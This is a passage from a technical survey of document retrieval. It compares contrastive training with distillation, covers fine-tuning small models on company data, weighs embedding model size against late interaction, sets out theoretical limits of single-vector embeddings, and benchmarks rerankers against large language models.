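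Real training uses many more passages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos process 256 questions at a time with seven hard negatives each, and the passages for the other questions also serve as negatives. The model therefore has to pick out the right passage for each question from 2,048. Text length also matters, because a common default setting cuts passages at 512 tokens, which would have truncated about 87% of their Greek training pairs.

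Rerankers can use the same loss, with the cross-encoder's score in place of s / τ. They can also learn from one pair at a time. The model then gives a probability ŷ that the passage is relevant, and the loss is −log(ŷ) for a relevant passage and −log(1 − ŷ) for an irrelevant one. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the passage is relevant and 1.61 if it isn't.

### Copying a teacher's scores and rankings

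Contrastive training treats every passage as simply right or wrong. A larger reranker can give finer information, for example that the other supplier's clause is a better match than the invoice. In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the scores of a larger teacher. The training software turns both models' scores into shares, as in the table above, and compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

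L = Σ tᵢ · log(tᵢ / uᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the teacher's share for passage i and uᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives three passages 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss is 0.155. Training raises the student's score for the first passage, lowers its score for the third and leaves the second alone, because both models already give it 0.25. A contrastive loss with the first passage as the only right answer would lower the second passage's score as well.

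*Distillation versus Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same questions and passages. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reranker trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions. On TREC DL 2020, a student with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.729 nDCG@10 with contrastive training and 0.755 with distillation. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 0.754 with contrastive training and 0.771 with distillation, which matched its teacher. Distillation's advantage was less reliable on BEIR, where the smallest student scored 0.531 with distillation and 0.533 with contrastive training. A student as large as the teacher gained nothing on TREC DL and scored lower on BEIR than the distilled 3-billion-parameter model. Distillation thus seems worthwhile mainly when a clearly stronger teacher exists.

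A teacher that only writes text can still train a student by supplying rankings. RankVicuna and RankZephyr are open models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each. According to Gruber, both learned to reproduce rankings that GPT-3.5 had written for MS MARCO questions, and RankZephyr then also learned from GPT-4's rankings. The student reads the question and the passages, and training raises the probability it gives to each next token of the teacher's list. The list gives the order of the passages but not how far apart they are in relevance, so it carries less information than scores. Ranking with GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per query at the time, which made a strong economic case for using a small model instead.

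### Microsoft's relevance labeller

The most detailed test of a student on company documents comes from Microsoft. In *Fine-tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers*, Huang, Schussheim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the teacher to train Phi-3.5 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) to score from 0 to 4 how well a document fits a query. Microsoft uses such scores to compare search systems offline, but a reranker makes the same kind of judgement.

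The dataset began with 1,500 internal documents and a table of common query patterns, such as an author's name followed by a file name. Software picked patterns in proportion to their frequency in real search traffic. GPT-4o wrote three queries for each pair of document and pattern, then revised them in a second call to make them more varied. BM25 then found four other documents for each query, and GPT-4o scored every query-document pair. If a query's own source document got a 0 or 1, GPT-4o scored it again. If the second score was also low, the pair stayed in the data as a negative example. Otherwise, the query was dropped.

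Phi-3.5 Mini first trained on INTERS, a public set of about 250,000 examples of search-related tasks. It then trained on the synthetic company data and two public web-search sets, one of which had about 4,000 human labels. The test used 923 query–document pairs from 228 queries, scored by trained human annotators. Pairwise accuracy is the share of document pairs for the same query that the model orders as people do. Two documents can also be judged equally relevant.

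| Labeller | nDCG, whole list | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, untrained for the task | 0.815 | 42.2% |
| Trained on public data only | 0.826 | 42.9% |
| 14,000 synthetic examples, queries not revised, no INTERS | 0.943 | 61.0% |
| 14,000 synthetic examples, no INTERS | 0.946 | 62.4% |
| 14,000 synthetic examples, full training | 0.953 | 63.8% |
| 24,000 synthetic examples, full training | 0.954 | 63.6% |
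| GPT-4o | 0.944 | 62.6% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the synthetic company data. Revising the queries raised pairwise accuracy by 1.4 points, but training on 10,000 more examples did not raise it further.

The small model's lead over GPT-4o is slight. Huang and colleagues tested only whether it was worse by more than a tiny margin, and rejected that with p = 0.012 for pairwise accuracy and p = 0.001 for nDCG. This is better evidence that the small model matches GPT-4o than that it beats it. The nDCG scores also look more impressive than they are, because with only about four documents per query even the untrained model scores 0.815. Pairwise accuracy is more informative, and it shows that the small model and GPT-4o each disagree with people on more than a third of the document pairs.

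The trained model processed 873 requests per minute on one A100 GPU, or about 7,000 on eight. Huang and colleagues report 17 times the throughput of GPT-4o but don't give GPT-4o's rate. If the comparison used eight GPUs, that rate would be about 410 requests per minute. They also calculate that the small model is 19 times as cost-effective, at $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.52 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10.00 for GPT-4o.

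That saving is measured against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The cheapest general models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, now cost slightly less per token than the tuned Phi. If either labels as well as GPT-4o did, the tuned Phi no longer has a cost advantage, although a company that can't send its documents to a vendor would still have a reason to train its own model.

### Why a student can match its teacher

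Scoring a document from 0 to 4 doesn't require most of GPT-4o's abilities, so a model with a few billion parameters can have enough capacity to score one kind of document, even if it is far weaker at other tasks.

Training can also average out some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a budget report by the right author but from the wrong year should score 2, and GPT-4o gives a different score at random one time in five. The student trains on hundreds of similar cases, mostly labeled 2, and learns to answer 2. Its scores are then correct more often than the labels it learned from.

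Averaging doesn't remove errors that the teacher makes consistently. The tuned Phi ordered 66.2% of document pairs the same way as GPT-4o and 63.8% the same way as people, so it probably copied some of GPT-4o's tendencies. It did avoid one: GPT-4o tended not to give a 0 even to completely off-topic documents, while the tuned Phi gave zeros where people did. The human labels in its training data may have helped, and so may the roughly even spread of scores from 0 to 4 in the synthetic data.

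The same small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, did badly at a more open task. Huang and colleagues also trained it to write queries that were relevant or irrelevant to a given document, but GPT-4o judged only 60.8% of its queries to be of the requested kind. For example, when asked for queries that should not lead to a document about adding a page in Word, it produced "Add Page".

### What training on a company's own documents adds

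Measured gains from training embedding models on specialised collections vary enormously:

| Collection | Model | Training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian support tickets (Mușetoiu) | bge-m3, 568 million | 4,835 real tickets | recall@10 | 0.663 | 0.850 |
| Greek legal documents (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | Nemotron, 1 billion | 65,773 questions over all subjects | nDCG@10 | 0.526 | 0.950 |
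| Greek financial documents | same model | same data | nDCG@10 | 0.194 | 0.722 |
| Greek medical documents | same model | same data | nDCG@10 | 0.159 | 0.687 |
| Slack messages (Paull) | Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion | synthetic questions | recall@10 | 0.710 | 0.731 |
| Enron emails (Paull) | same type of model | synthetic questions | recall@10 | 0.550 | 0.566 |

The Greek gains are so large because the original model could barely search Greek text. BM25 already scored 0.884 on the legal documents, 0.625 on the financial and 0.660 on the medical. The trained model scored 0.03 to 0.10 higher than BM25, and the difference on the medical documents could be due to chance.

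Models that start out strong usually gain less. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B on synthetic data for three collections without labelled training sets, and its nDCG@10 rose by 4.6% on legal cases, 1.5% on biomedical evidence and 1.1% on scientific search. The smaller BGE-M3 gained 0.7%, 27.6% and 1.5% respectively. Cisco reports that recall@10 rose by up to 6.8 points when a 1-billion-parameter Nvidia model was trained on synthetic company data.

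Rerankers benefit as well. On 2,580 Greek queries, the first stage alone scored 0.825 nDCG@10. Adding a 1-billion-parameter reranker as released raised the score to 0.857, and training the reranker on Greek raised it to 0.886.

A few thousand good examples can be enough, as with the support tickets. Results improve slowly with more data. When Lyu and colleagues increased the number of synthetic examples from 10,000 to 320,000 on MS MARCO, nDCG@10 rose only from 0.309 to 0.332.

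Training a small retrieval model on poor examples can make it worse. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested legal search with 170 real queries from public defenders in New Jersey. E5-large-v2, an embedding model with 335 million parameters, had a recall@5 of 0.274 before this training. Training it on synthetic questions from a simple prompt lowered recall to 0.238. For a second set, the team trained the question-writing model on real defenders' queries and filtered out weak pairs and procedural passages, which raised E5's recall to 0.311. Adding a short legal analysis to each query, in both training and use, raised it to 0.363, close to the 0.371 that Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored without this training. The results from the second set may be somewhat inflated, because the question-writing model learned from the same group of queries that the test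 used.

### What the model loses elsewhere

Training on one kind of text can damage search on another. After Mușetoiu trained bge-m3 on support tickets, the model's recall@10 on the agency's procedures and manuals fell from 0.881 to 0.849. The drop amounts to only four of the 126 test questions, but the right documents also ranked lower on average. Mușetoiu noticed the damage only after building a separate test for these documents. Adding 1,962 synthetic question pairs from them brought recall back to 0.881 and kept the gain on tickets. The final training run took 72 minutes on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

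The loss can occur even within one subject. Stammbach and colleagues trained E5-large-v2 on LePaRD, a dataset that links passages of US court opinions to the precedents they quote. The model's recall@5 rose by 19 points on LePaRD but fell by 8 on the defenders' queries, which are also about US law.

How long a model trains also matters. In *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025), six rounds of training on questions from the website Quora raised precision on Quora questions by 22% but lowered it on medical questions by 8%. Gentler training on the same data raised medical precision by 4%. Fine-tuning therefore does not have to reduce performance outside the training domain, and the fine-tuned models in *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) scored about the same as before on a broad benchmark of other tasks.

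### When the same generator writes the test

Many of these gains come from tests in which the same language model wrote both the training and test questions. Paull kept the two sets separate, but GPT-4o wrote both, about the same documents. If the model writing the questions tends to use certain phrasings or reuse words from the passage, the small model can learn those patterns and score well without getting better at real questions.

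Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw signs of this when their system's lead over BM25 fell from 0.080 on held-out synthetic questions to roughly 0.04 on questions from real users. They describe the second figure as an internal observation and don't report how many queries it is based on, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Even a test built from real text can differ from daily use. In the ticket test, the query is a user's description of a problem, and the right answer is the resolution of that same ticket. A new problem has no resolution yet, so the assistant has to find a similar old ticket, which may be harder.

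The best protection is a set of real questions that neither the generator nor the small model has seen, with answers that people have checked. The set has to be fairly large to detect small gains. With 300 questions and one right document each, a recall of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.04, which is twice the improvement that Paull measured on Slack.

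## Do larger embedding models find more of the right documents?

When two embedding models come from the same family and are trained on the same examples, the larger one usually finds slightly more of the right documents. In *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) turned language models of several sizes into embedding models with one training recipe and tested them on 13 BEIR datasets. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the Qwen3 models' average nDCG@10 from 60.9 to 62.4 (all nDCG scores in this section are on a scale of 0 to 100), but the larger model took 81% longer to turn a query into a vector.

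Mixture-of-experts models offer some of the benefit of size for less computation. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | nDCG@10 | Encoding time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion | 56.6 | 0.20 ms |
| OLMo mixture of experts | 7 billion | 1.28 billion | 59.6 | 0.32 ms |
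| OLMo-7B | 6.89 billion | 6.89 billion | 58.6 | 1.17 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.02 billion | 4.02 billion | 60.9 | 0.70 ms |
| Qwen3 mixture of experts | 30 billion | 3.35 billion | 62.3 | 1.04 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.19 billion | 8.19 billion | 62.4 | 1.27 ms |

The OLMo mixture is the clearest win, since it beats a conventional model of about the same total size and runs 3.7 times as fast. The Qwen3 mixture cuts running time by only 18%, and all 30 billion of its parameters have to stay in memory. At two bytes each, they need 60 gigabytes, compared with 16 for Qwen3-8B, so a company with light traffic would probably pay less for the conventional model.

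A mixture-of-experts embedding model can use fewer experts to encode queries than it used for documents, without rebuilding the index. A Gemma 4 model kept 99.2% of its retrieval score and encoded queries 26% faster when it used four experts per token instead of eight. With eight experts, it scored 62.5, the highest in the test. Reranking its top 200 results with a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker lowered the score to 60.6.

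### Questions that take reasoning

Differences in training can easily outweigh differences in size. Abdallah and colleagues ran 14 retrievers on BRIGHT's 12 reasoning-heavy datasets. Nine of them are shown here:

| Retriever | Parameters | nDCG@10 | Documents indexed per second | Mean time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 14.5 | 7,950 | 62 ms |
| BGE-Large | 335 million | 13.7 | 347 | 19 ms |
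| SBERT | 110 million | 14.9 | 937 | 12 ms |
| E5-Mistral | 7 billion | 17.9 | 13 | 231 ms |
| Instructor-XL | 1.5 billion | 18.9 | 29 | 53 ms |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 7 billion | 23.3 | 16 | 209 ms |
| RaDeR | 7 billion | 23.5 | 37 | 37 ms |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 24.1 | 37 | 38 ms |
| Diver | 4 billion | 29.4 | 68 | 28 ms |

E5-Mistral is 64 times the size of SBERT and scored only three points higher. If the archive with the Harlow contract splits into 2 million passages, SBERT would index it in 36 minutes at these speeds and E5-Mistral in 42 hours. Both times would be shorter in practice, because the test fed the models one document at a time.

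The last three models in the table learned from examples that require reasoning, while the general 7-billion-parameter models learned mostly from questions and passages on the same subject. Training on such examples doesn't help equally on every task. RaDeR beat GTE-Qwen2 by 10 points on finding maths questions that use the same theorem, but lost to it by 8 on biology. *RaDeR* (2025) includes a version built on GTE-Qwen2, which scored 25.5, so the extra training added about two points overall. Diver's lead is much larger. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) also reports a lead for Diver, which scored 28.9 against 26.3 for a rival with 7 billion parameters, while a newer version of Diver scored 30.6.

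Abdallah and colleagues attribute the speed gap to architecture and shorter inputs, but RaDeR is about as large as GTE-Qwen2 and comes from the same family of language models, so it shouldn't run more than five times as fast. Their memory measurements suggest that the software spread the general models over four GPUs, which slows down single queries because data has to pass between the GPUs. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. RaDeR and ReasonIR used 13 to 14 gigabytes on a GPU, while the general models used 3 to 3.5 gigabytes on each GPU. On equal hardware, Diver would still be faster than a model of nearly twice its size, but probably by a factor of about two rather than eight.

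Diver also had the highest recall. On eight of the datasets, its recall@10 was 32.7%, compared with 24.7% for GTE-Qwen2, 18.6% for E5-Mistral and 17.1% for SBERT. When the collections held whole web pages instead of short passages, recall was 69.6% for Diver, 67.2% for GTE-Qwen2, 64.6% for E5-Mistral and 46.0% for SBERT. There the large general models clearly found more than the small ones, and Diver, the specialist, lost most of its lead. SBERT's recall must be lower partly because it reads at most 512 tokens of a page. But a long input limit isn't enough, since the 137-million-parameter Nomic model accepts 8,192 tokens and found only 24.8%.

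### Rewording, keywords and confidence

Specialised training can make a model sensitive to how a query is worded. When Abdallah and colleagues replaced up to three words of each query with dictionary synonyms, ReasonIR's score fell from 24.1 to 18.7. GTE-Qwen2 rose slightly, from 23.3 to 24.5, and the small BGE model lost at most 2% of its score under any of the changes tested. Ordinary rewording by users is probably less damaging than ReasonIR's drop suggests, because automatic synonyms often don't quite fit the context and full paraphrases did less harm. The test did not include Diver.

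Combining an embedding model with BM25 improves the weaker models' results and takes little extra compute. The simplest method scales both sets of scores to the same range and averages them. It raised the 335-million-parameter Instructor-Large from 14.2 to 19.1, above the 18.3 that the 7-billion-parameter SFR-Mistral scored alone. Stronger models lost accuracy, with GTE-Qwen2 falling to 21.3 and ReasonIR to 21.2, because BM25 ranked documents higher when they shared words with the query but didn't help to answer it.

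The score of the top result is a poor guide to whether a search has failed. Abdallah and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful query has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one. They counted a query as successful if a relevant document was in the top ten results. The AUROC was 0.602 for BM25, 0.584 for Diver and 0.544 for SBERT, where chance would give 0.5. A system that used these scores to send only failed searches to a more expensive model would send many successful ones too and miss many failures.

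### Ordinary search questions

Looking up a notice period is more like web search than like the tasks in BRIGHT. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) tested 33 retrievers on seven datasets, three of which are in the table. LoTTE consists of forum questions on niche subjects, and its score is the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top five results.

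| Retriever | Parameters | TREC DL 2019, nDCG@10 | BEIR, nDCG@10 | LoTTE, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 51.2 | 42.7 | 47.7% |
| SPLADE-v3 | about 110 million | 72.5 | 50.8 | 70.1% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 300 million | 71.8 | 56.0 | 77.4% |
| GTE-large v1.5 | about 430 million | 70.8 | 58.7 | 79.4% |
| RepLLaMA | 7 billion | 74.1 | 53.4 | 76.2% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 7 billion | 75.3 | 61.2 | 87.6% |

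NV-Embed-v2 scored highest on these three datasets and on TREC DL 2020, so the best large model does find more of the right documents. But RepLLaMA, which is just as large, scored below two much smaller models on BEIR and LoTTE. Velev concludes that size predicts latency but not effectiveness, which is a fair description of most models, though not of the best ones.

SPLADE-v3 is a learned version of keyword search. A small language model gives each text a weight for every word in its vocabulary, including related words that the text doesn't contain, so a clause about terminating an agreement can get some weight for "cancel". The weights go into the same kind of index as BM25's. SPLADE-v3 came within three points of NV-Embed-v2 on both TREC DL sets, whose passages come from MS MARCO, and had the best result of all on MS MARCO itself. But it was 10 points behind on BEIR, so it seems to come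 close only on the kind of search it was trained for.

On TREC DL 2019, SPLADE-v3 took 126 milliseconds per query and NV-Embed-v2 took 1,292. These times include the time to load the index, which adds a lot to each query because TREC DL 2019 has few of them. The late-interaction model ColBERTv2 took 659 milliseconds per query on TREC DL 2019 but 79 on MS MARCO, which has the same passages and far more queries. The BEIR times, 159 milliseconds for NV-Embed-v2 and 37 for GTE-large, are probably closer to those of a running service. An employee wouldn't notice that difference, which at $40 an hour costs about a tenth of a cent in working time per query. Indexing time and the larger GPU are better reasons to choose the small model.

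Some models expect an instruction with each query, and its wording can matter more than any of this. Velev gave several of these models the same instruction for all datasets. KaLM-Embedding, which has 0.5 billion parameters, scored 9 points below its published BEIR result, and Velev attributes most of the loss to wording. NV-Embed-v2 lost 2.7 points.

### Letting a large model rewrite the query

A large model can also help by writing the search query, which requires no change to the index. Given the question "How much warning does Harlow need before we leave?", it could write a paragraph about termination clauses and written notice, and a keyword search on that paragraph would find clause 14.

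BRIGHT comes with rewritten queries of this kind from five language models. Abdallah and colleagues found that GPT-4's versions raised BM25 from 14.5 to 27.0, higher than every general embedding model scored with the original queries. Contriever, with 110 million parameters, rose from 11.1 to 22.5. Diver gained less, from 29.4 to 32.3, because it already does some of what rewriting does. A complete system that combines Diver with rewriting and reranking reached 45.8 in *DIVER* (2025).

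The gain from rewriting a query depends on the model that rewrites it and on the subject. GPT-4's rewrites raised scores by an average of 6.1 points across all 14 retrievers, but those from GritLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, raised them by only 0.3, and BM25 reached only 19.4 with them. Biology queries gained about 15 points from GPT-4's rewriting, while competition maths and programming problems lost 2 to 4 points on average, probably because they were already precise and the added text was a distraction. A question that names the supplier and the clause has less to gain from rewriting than a vague one.

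The gains are smaller but still worthwhile on more ordinary collections. In Velev's test, having the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 write an imaginary answer to each query before the search raised BM25's score from 42.7 to 46.2 on BEIR and from 51.2 to 63.4 on TREC DL 2019. *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval* (2026) reports gains of 4.8% to 9.5% in nDCG@10 for SPLADE-v3 on three scientific and medical collections.

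Abdallah and colleagues call rewriting essentially free for small retrievers, but they timed only the search with the longer query, not the writing of it. GPT-4's rewritten queries average about 745 tokens. At late-2026 prices, generating that many tokens costs $0.03 with GPT-6.2 Astra, as much as Neon's estimate for an entire multi-step search, or $0.0004 with GPT-6 Luna. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the user also waits more than seven seconds. *Your Dense Retriever is Secretly an Expeditious Reasoner* (2025) replaces the language model with a small trained component for some queries to try to avoid part of this cost and delay.

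### More vectors instead of more parameters

A small model can also improve by keeping more vectors for each document. In *ModernVBERT*, Teiletche, Macé and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 250-million-parameter model that searches images of pages, which suits scanned contracts and tables. BiModernVBERT stores one vector per page, while ColModernVBERT stores several and uses late interaction. The scores are averages over the first two ViDoRe benchmarks, using only English documents for the second, and the times are for encoding a query on an ordinary processor.

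| Model | Parameters | Vectors per page | nDCG@5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiModernVBERT | 250 million | one | 49.7 | 20 ms |
| ColModernVBERT | 250 million | many | 68.6 | 20 ms |
| ColPali | 2.9 billion | many | 69.2 | 175 ms |
| GME-Qwen2 | 8.3 billion | one | 75.8 | 412 ms |
| NemoRetriever-3B | 4.4 billion | many | 78.7 | 155 ms |

Late interaction added 19 points at the same model size and let ColModernVBERT match a model 12 times as large. ColModernVBERT is 10 points behind the best model, so size still matters for retrieving page images.

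Part of its strength comes from reading in both directions. Most page-image retrievers start from chatbot-style models, in which each token's vector can reflect only what comes before it, so the vector for a heading at the top of a page contains nothing about the text below. In a controlled comparison, Teiletche and colleagues found that a model reading in both directions outscored one reading in a single direction by 10.6 points when both used late interaction, but by only 1.6 points when both used a single vector.

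Storing many vectors per page takes far more space than storing one. At a resolution of 2,048 pixels, the model cuts an upright A4 page into 12 tiles, adds a reduced copy of the whole page, and keeps 64 vectors for each of these 13 images, which makes 832 vectors per page. If each vector has 128 numbers of two bytes, a page takes up 213 kilobytes. The Harlow archive, at perhaps 800,000 pages, would need 170 gigabytes, compared with about 1.2 gigabytes for a single vector of 768 numbers per page. Storing 170 gigabytes at OpenAI's file search rate would cost about $500 a month. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several ways to shrink such an index by merging or transforming the stored vectors.

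### What a single vector cannot represent

Single-vector search also has a mathematical limit. Take a collection of n documents, and suppose that for every possible set of k documents, some query should rank exactly those k at the top. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that the vectors then need at least this many dimensions:

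d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Each relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one, and all vectors have length 1.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. If two queries have different answers, there is a document i that only the first should return and a document j that only the second should return. The first query must score i at least 2γ above j, and the second must do the reverse. With document vectors of length 1, the two query vectors must then be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. At most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them fit, so C(n, k) can't be larger than that.

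For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two documents and 52 for sets of ten. Most current models have between 1,000 and 4,000 dimensions, so the theorem is no obstacle to looking up a fact in one or two documents. For sets of 1,000 the bound is 3,296, but no embedding could reach γ = 0.1 for all sets of that size anyway. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest possible γ for all sets of k is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are, which is 0.016 for k = 1,000. It also proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k) is enough to reach this largest γ. For sets of ten, that number rises by only 60% when going from a million documents to a billion.

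Weller and colleagues also built a test, LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two people do. The answers cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. Single-vector models did very poorly. Recall@100 was 18.9% for Promptriever, which has 8 billion parameters, 8.3% for E5-Mistral and under 5% for Qwen3 Embedding. It was 93.6% for BM25 and 54.8% for GTE-ModernColBERT, a late-interaction model with about 150 million parameters.

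The theorem doesn't explain these failures. Weller and colleagues needed only 12 dimensions to represent all pairs of the 46 people when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, yet models with 4,096 dimensions failed. A likelier explanation is that embedding models learn to capture what a text is about, and a list of dozens of unrelated likes isn't about anything in particular. Researchers disagree about whether training can fix this. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples, and its recall@10 on the full test reached only 2.8%. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work recovered much of the gap by training on the task.

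BM25 does well because it effectively has one dimension for every word in the collection, but this advantage depends on exact word matches. In a version of the test with only the 46 relevant documents, replacing the things people liked with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them together with the original 46 documents, but reading every document works only for tiny collections.

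Late interaction has a more general advantage for queries with several conditions, such as "contracts with a supplier in Germany or Austria and a notice period of 60 or 90 days". Agarwal and colleagues construct a scheme with one query vector for each condition. The scheme matches each query vector to its best counterpart in the document, which works as an "or" because one satisfied alternative is enough for full credit. It then adds up the matches, which works as an "and" because a document gets the full score only if it satisfies every condition. They prove that for some collections of this kind, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while the size of the late-interaction representation grows only polynomially. The scheme is far from practical, since even two conditions would require 772 million vectors per document.

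Their experiment, which is more relevant to real systems, uses a synthetic shop with 50,000 products and queries of this and-or form. Before training on the task, late-interaction models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector models, and afterwards about twice as high. The gap remained in Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both kinds of representation from the same model, so differences in model size or training data cannot explain it.

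## Do purpose-built rerankers order passages as well as large language models do?

The best purpose-built rerankers of 2026 order passages about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, for less than a hundredth of its cost. There is less evidence on how they compare with newer frontier models, and the frontier models did slightly better in the most recent test.

### One passage at a time, or a whole list

A pointwise reranker, such as a cross-encoder, judges each candidate without seeing the others. A listwise reranker reads several candidates together and puts them in order. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as listwise rerankers, a method known as RankGPT. The model reads numbered passages and lists their numbers in order of relevance.

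The models of the time couldn't handle 100 passages at once, so RankGPT works through the list from the bottom in windows of 20. The model first ranks the passages at positions 81 to 100. The window then moves up ten places at a time, reaching the top on the ninth request. If clause 14 of the Harlow contract starts at rank 30, it first appears in the window from 21 to 40. If the model ranks it in the top ten there, it is also in the next window, from 11 to 30, and can rise again. One pass brings the ten best passages to the top, as long as the model makes no mistakes. Because the windows overlap, the model reads 180 passages, counting repeats, to rank 100.

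GPT-4 ordered passages better than the best trained reranker in the test, the 3-billion-parameter monoT5. On nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.756 to monoT5's 0.718 on TREC DL 2019 and averaged 0.537 to 0.514 on eight BEIR sets. It also led by 0.905 to 0.846 on 21 questions about events after its release, whose answers it couldn't have memorised. GPT-4 cost $0.596 per query.

The same study showed that a much smaller model can learn this ability. Sun and colleagues trained a cross-encoder with 435 million parameters on GPT-3.5's rankings for 10,000 queries. It scored 0.530 on BEIR, well above GPT-3.5's 0.494 and close to GPT-4's score. They suggest that the small model did better than GPT-3.5 because it ranks passages more consistently, whereas GPT-3.5's rankings were often unstable.

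You can ask a decision model to rank passages in two ways: with one yes/no question per passage, which is pointwise, or with one multiple-choice question per query, which is close to listwise. Which is faster depends on the length of the passages. In Gruber's tests of Perplexity Decider v1.2, 100 short passages took 0.6 seconds as one multiple-choice question and 1.8 seconds as separate yes/no questions. With 20 long documents, multiple choice took 7.1 seconds and yes/no questions took 1.1 seconds. The yes/no times assume that the software sends all the requests simultaneously.

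### Thirty-one systems, the same candidates

Gruber compared nine dedicated rerankers, which are models trained only to judge relevance, with 19 decision models from 12 vendors. Gruber ran three of the decision models in both forms, for a total of 22 setups. Every system reordered the same candidates on 35 test sets containing 3,315 different queries. The test sets fall into six families: TREC DL, BEIR, BRIGHT, full-length news articles, long German documents and 2,000-token chunks of long documents.

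Gruber used a paired bootstrap to check whether a gap between two systems could be due to chance. This method redraws the queries in each set at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap each time. The middle 95% of these gaps form an interval. If it excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The table gives the mean nDCG@10 of the six families, the cost per 1,000 queries and the nDCG@10 for each family.

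| System | Mean | Cost | TREC DL | BEIR | BRIGHT | German | Chunks | Full articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage Rerank 3 | 0.540 | $2.84 | 0.742 | 0.543 | 0.233 | 0.507 | 0.628 | 0.588 |
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | 0.540 | $5.05 | 0.729 | 0.547 | 0.235 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2, yes/no | 0.540 | $1.27 | 0.723 | 0.528 | 0.253 | 0.514 | 0.626 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3, multiple choice | 0.538 | $0.99 | 0.712 | 0.529 | 0.263 | 0.530 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
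| Nemotron 3.5 Rerank (8.38 billion) | 0.536 | $2.80 | 0.718 | 0.552 | 0.205 | 0.524 | 0.627 | 0.591 |
| Microsoft Decision 1, yes/no | 0.535 | $2.45 | 0.766 | 0.522 | 0.246 | 0.487 | 0.615 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3 Reranker (8.19 billion) | 0.522 | $12.48 | 0.702 | 0.542 | 0.204 | 0.524 | 0.601 | 0.556 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 (568 million) | 0.471 | $0.60 | 0.702 | 0.493 | 0.127 | 0.473 | 0.554 | 0.475 |
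| MiniLM-L6 (22.7 million) | 0.422 | – | 0.701 | 0.471 | 0.121 | 0.289 | 0.497 | 0.454 |
| First stage only | 0.426 | – | 0.493 | 0.438 | 0.137 | 0.507 | 0.579 | 0.401 |

Perplexity Decider v1.2 ties the two best commercial rerankers at 0.540 and costs less than half as much as the cheaper of them. Dedicated rerankers lead by about 0.02 on BEIR, but on BRIGHT, where finding the right document takes reasoning, 17 of the 22 decision-model setups beat the best dedicated reranker.

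Microsoft Decision 1 has the best result on the TREC DL tests, but they contain only 97 queries. The queries come from Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, so the model may have seen similar data in training.

On the chunks, which are closest to what a company would search, the best systems of both kinds score within 0.01 of each other. This test is too easy, though, because a chunk is labelled relevant if its whole document is. Any page of the Harlow contract would earn the same credit as clause 14, so a reranker that reliably finds the exact clause could be better than its score indicates.

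Reranking doesn't always help. On Touché-2020, a BEIR set of debate questions, BM25 alone scored 0.442, while the best of the 31 systems scored 0.411. GPT-4 also did worse than BM25 on this set in 2023.

Gruber ran each system only once per set, and many sets share queries, so the intervals are too narrow. The tie at the top is still fairly robust, because changing the weighting reorders the leading systems but keeps the gaps between them within 0.01. If the 35 sets are weighted equally, Perplexity Decider v1.3 leads with 0.459, followed by v1.2. Gruber didn't test Cohere's Rerank 5, which came out in October 2026 and may be better than any of the systems tested.

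### What size and training contribute

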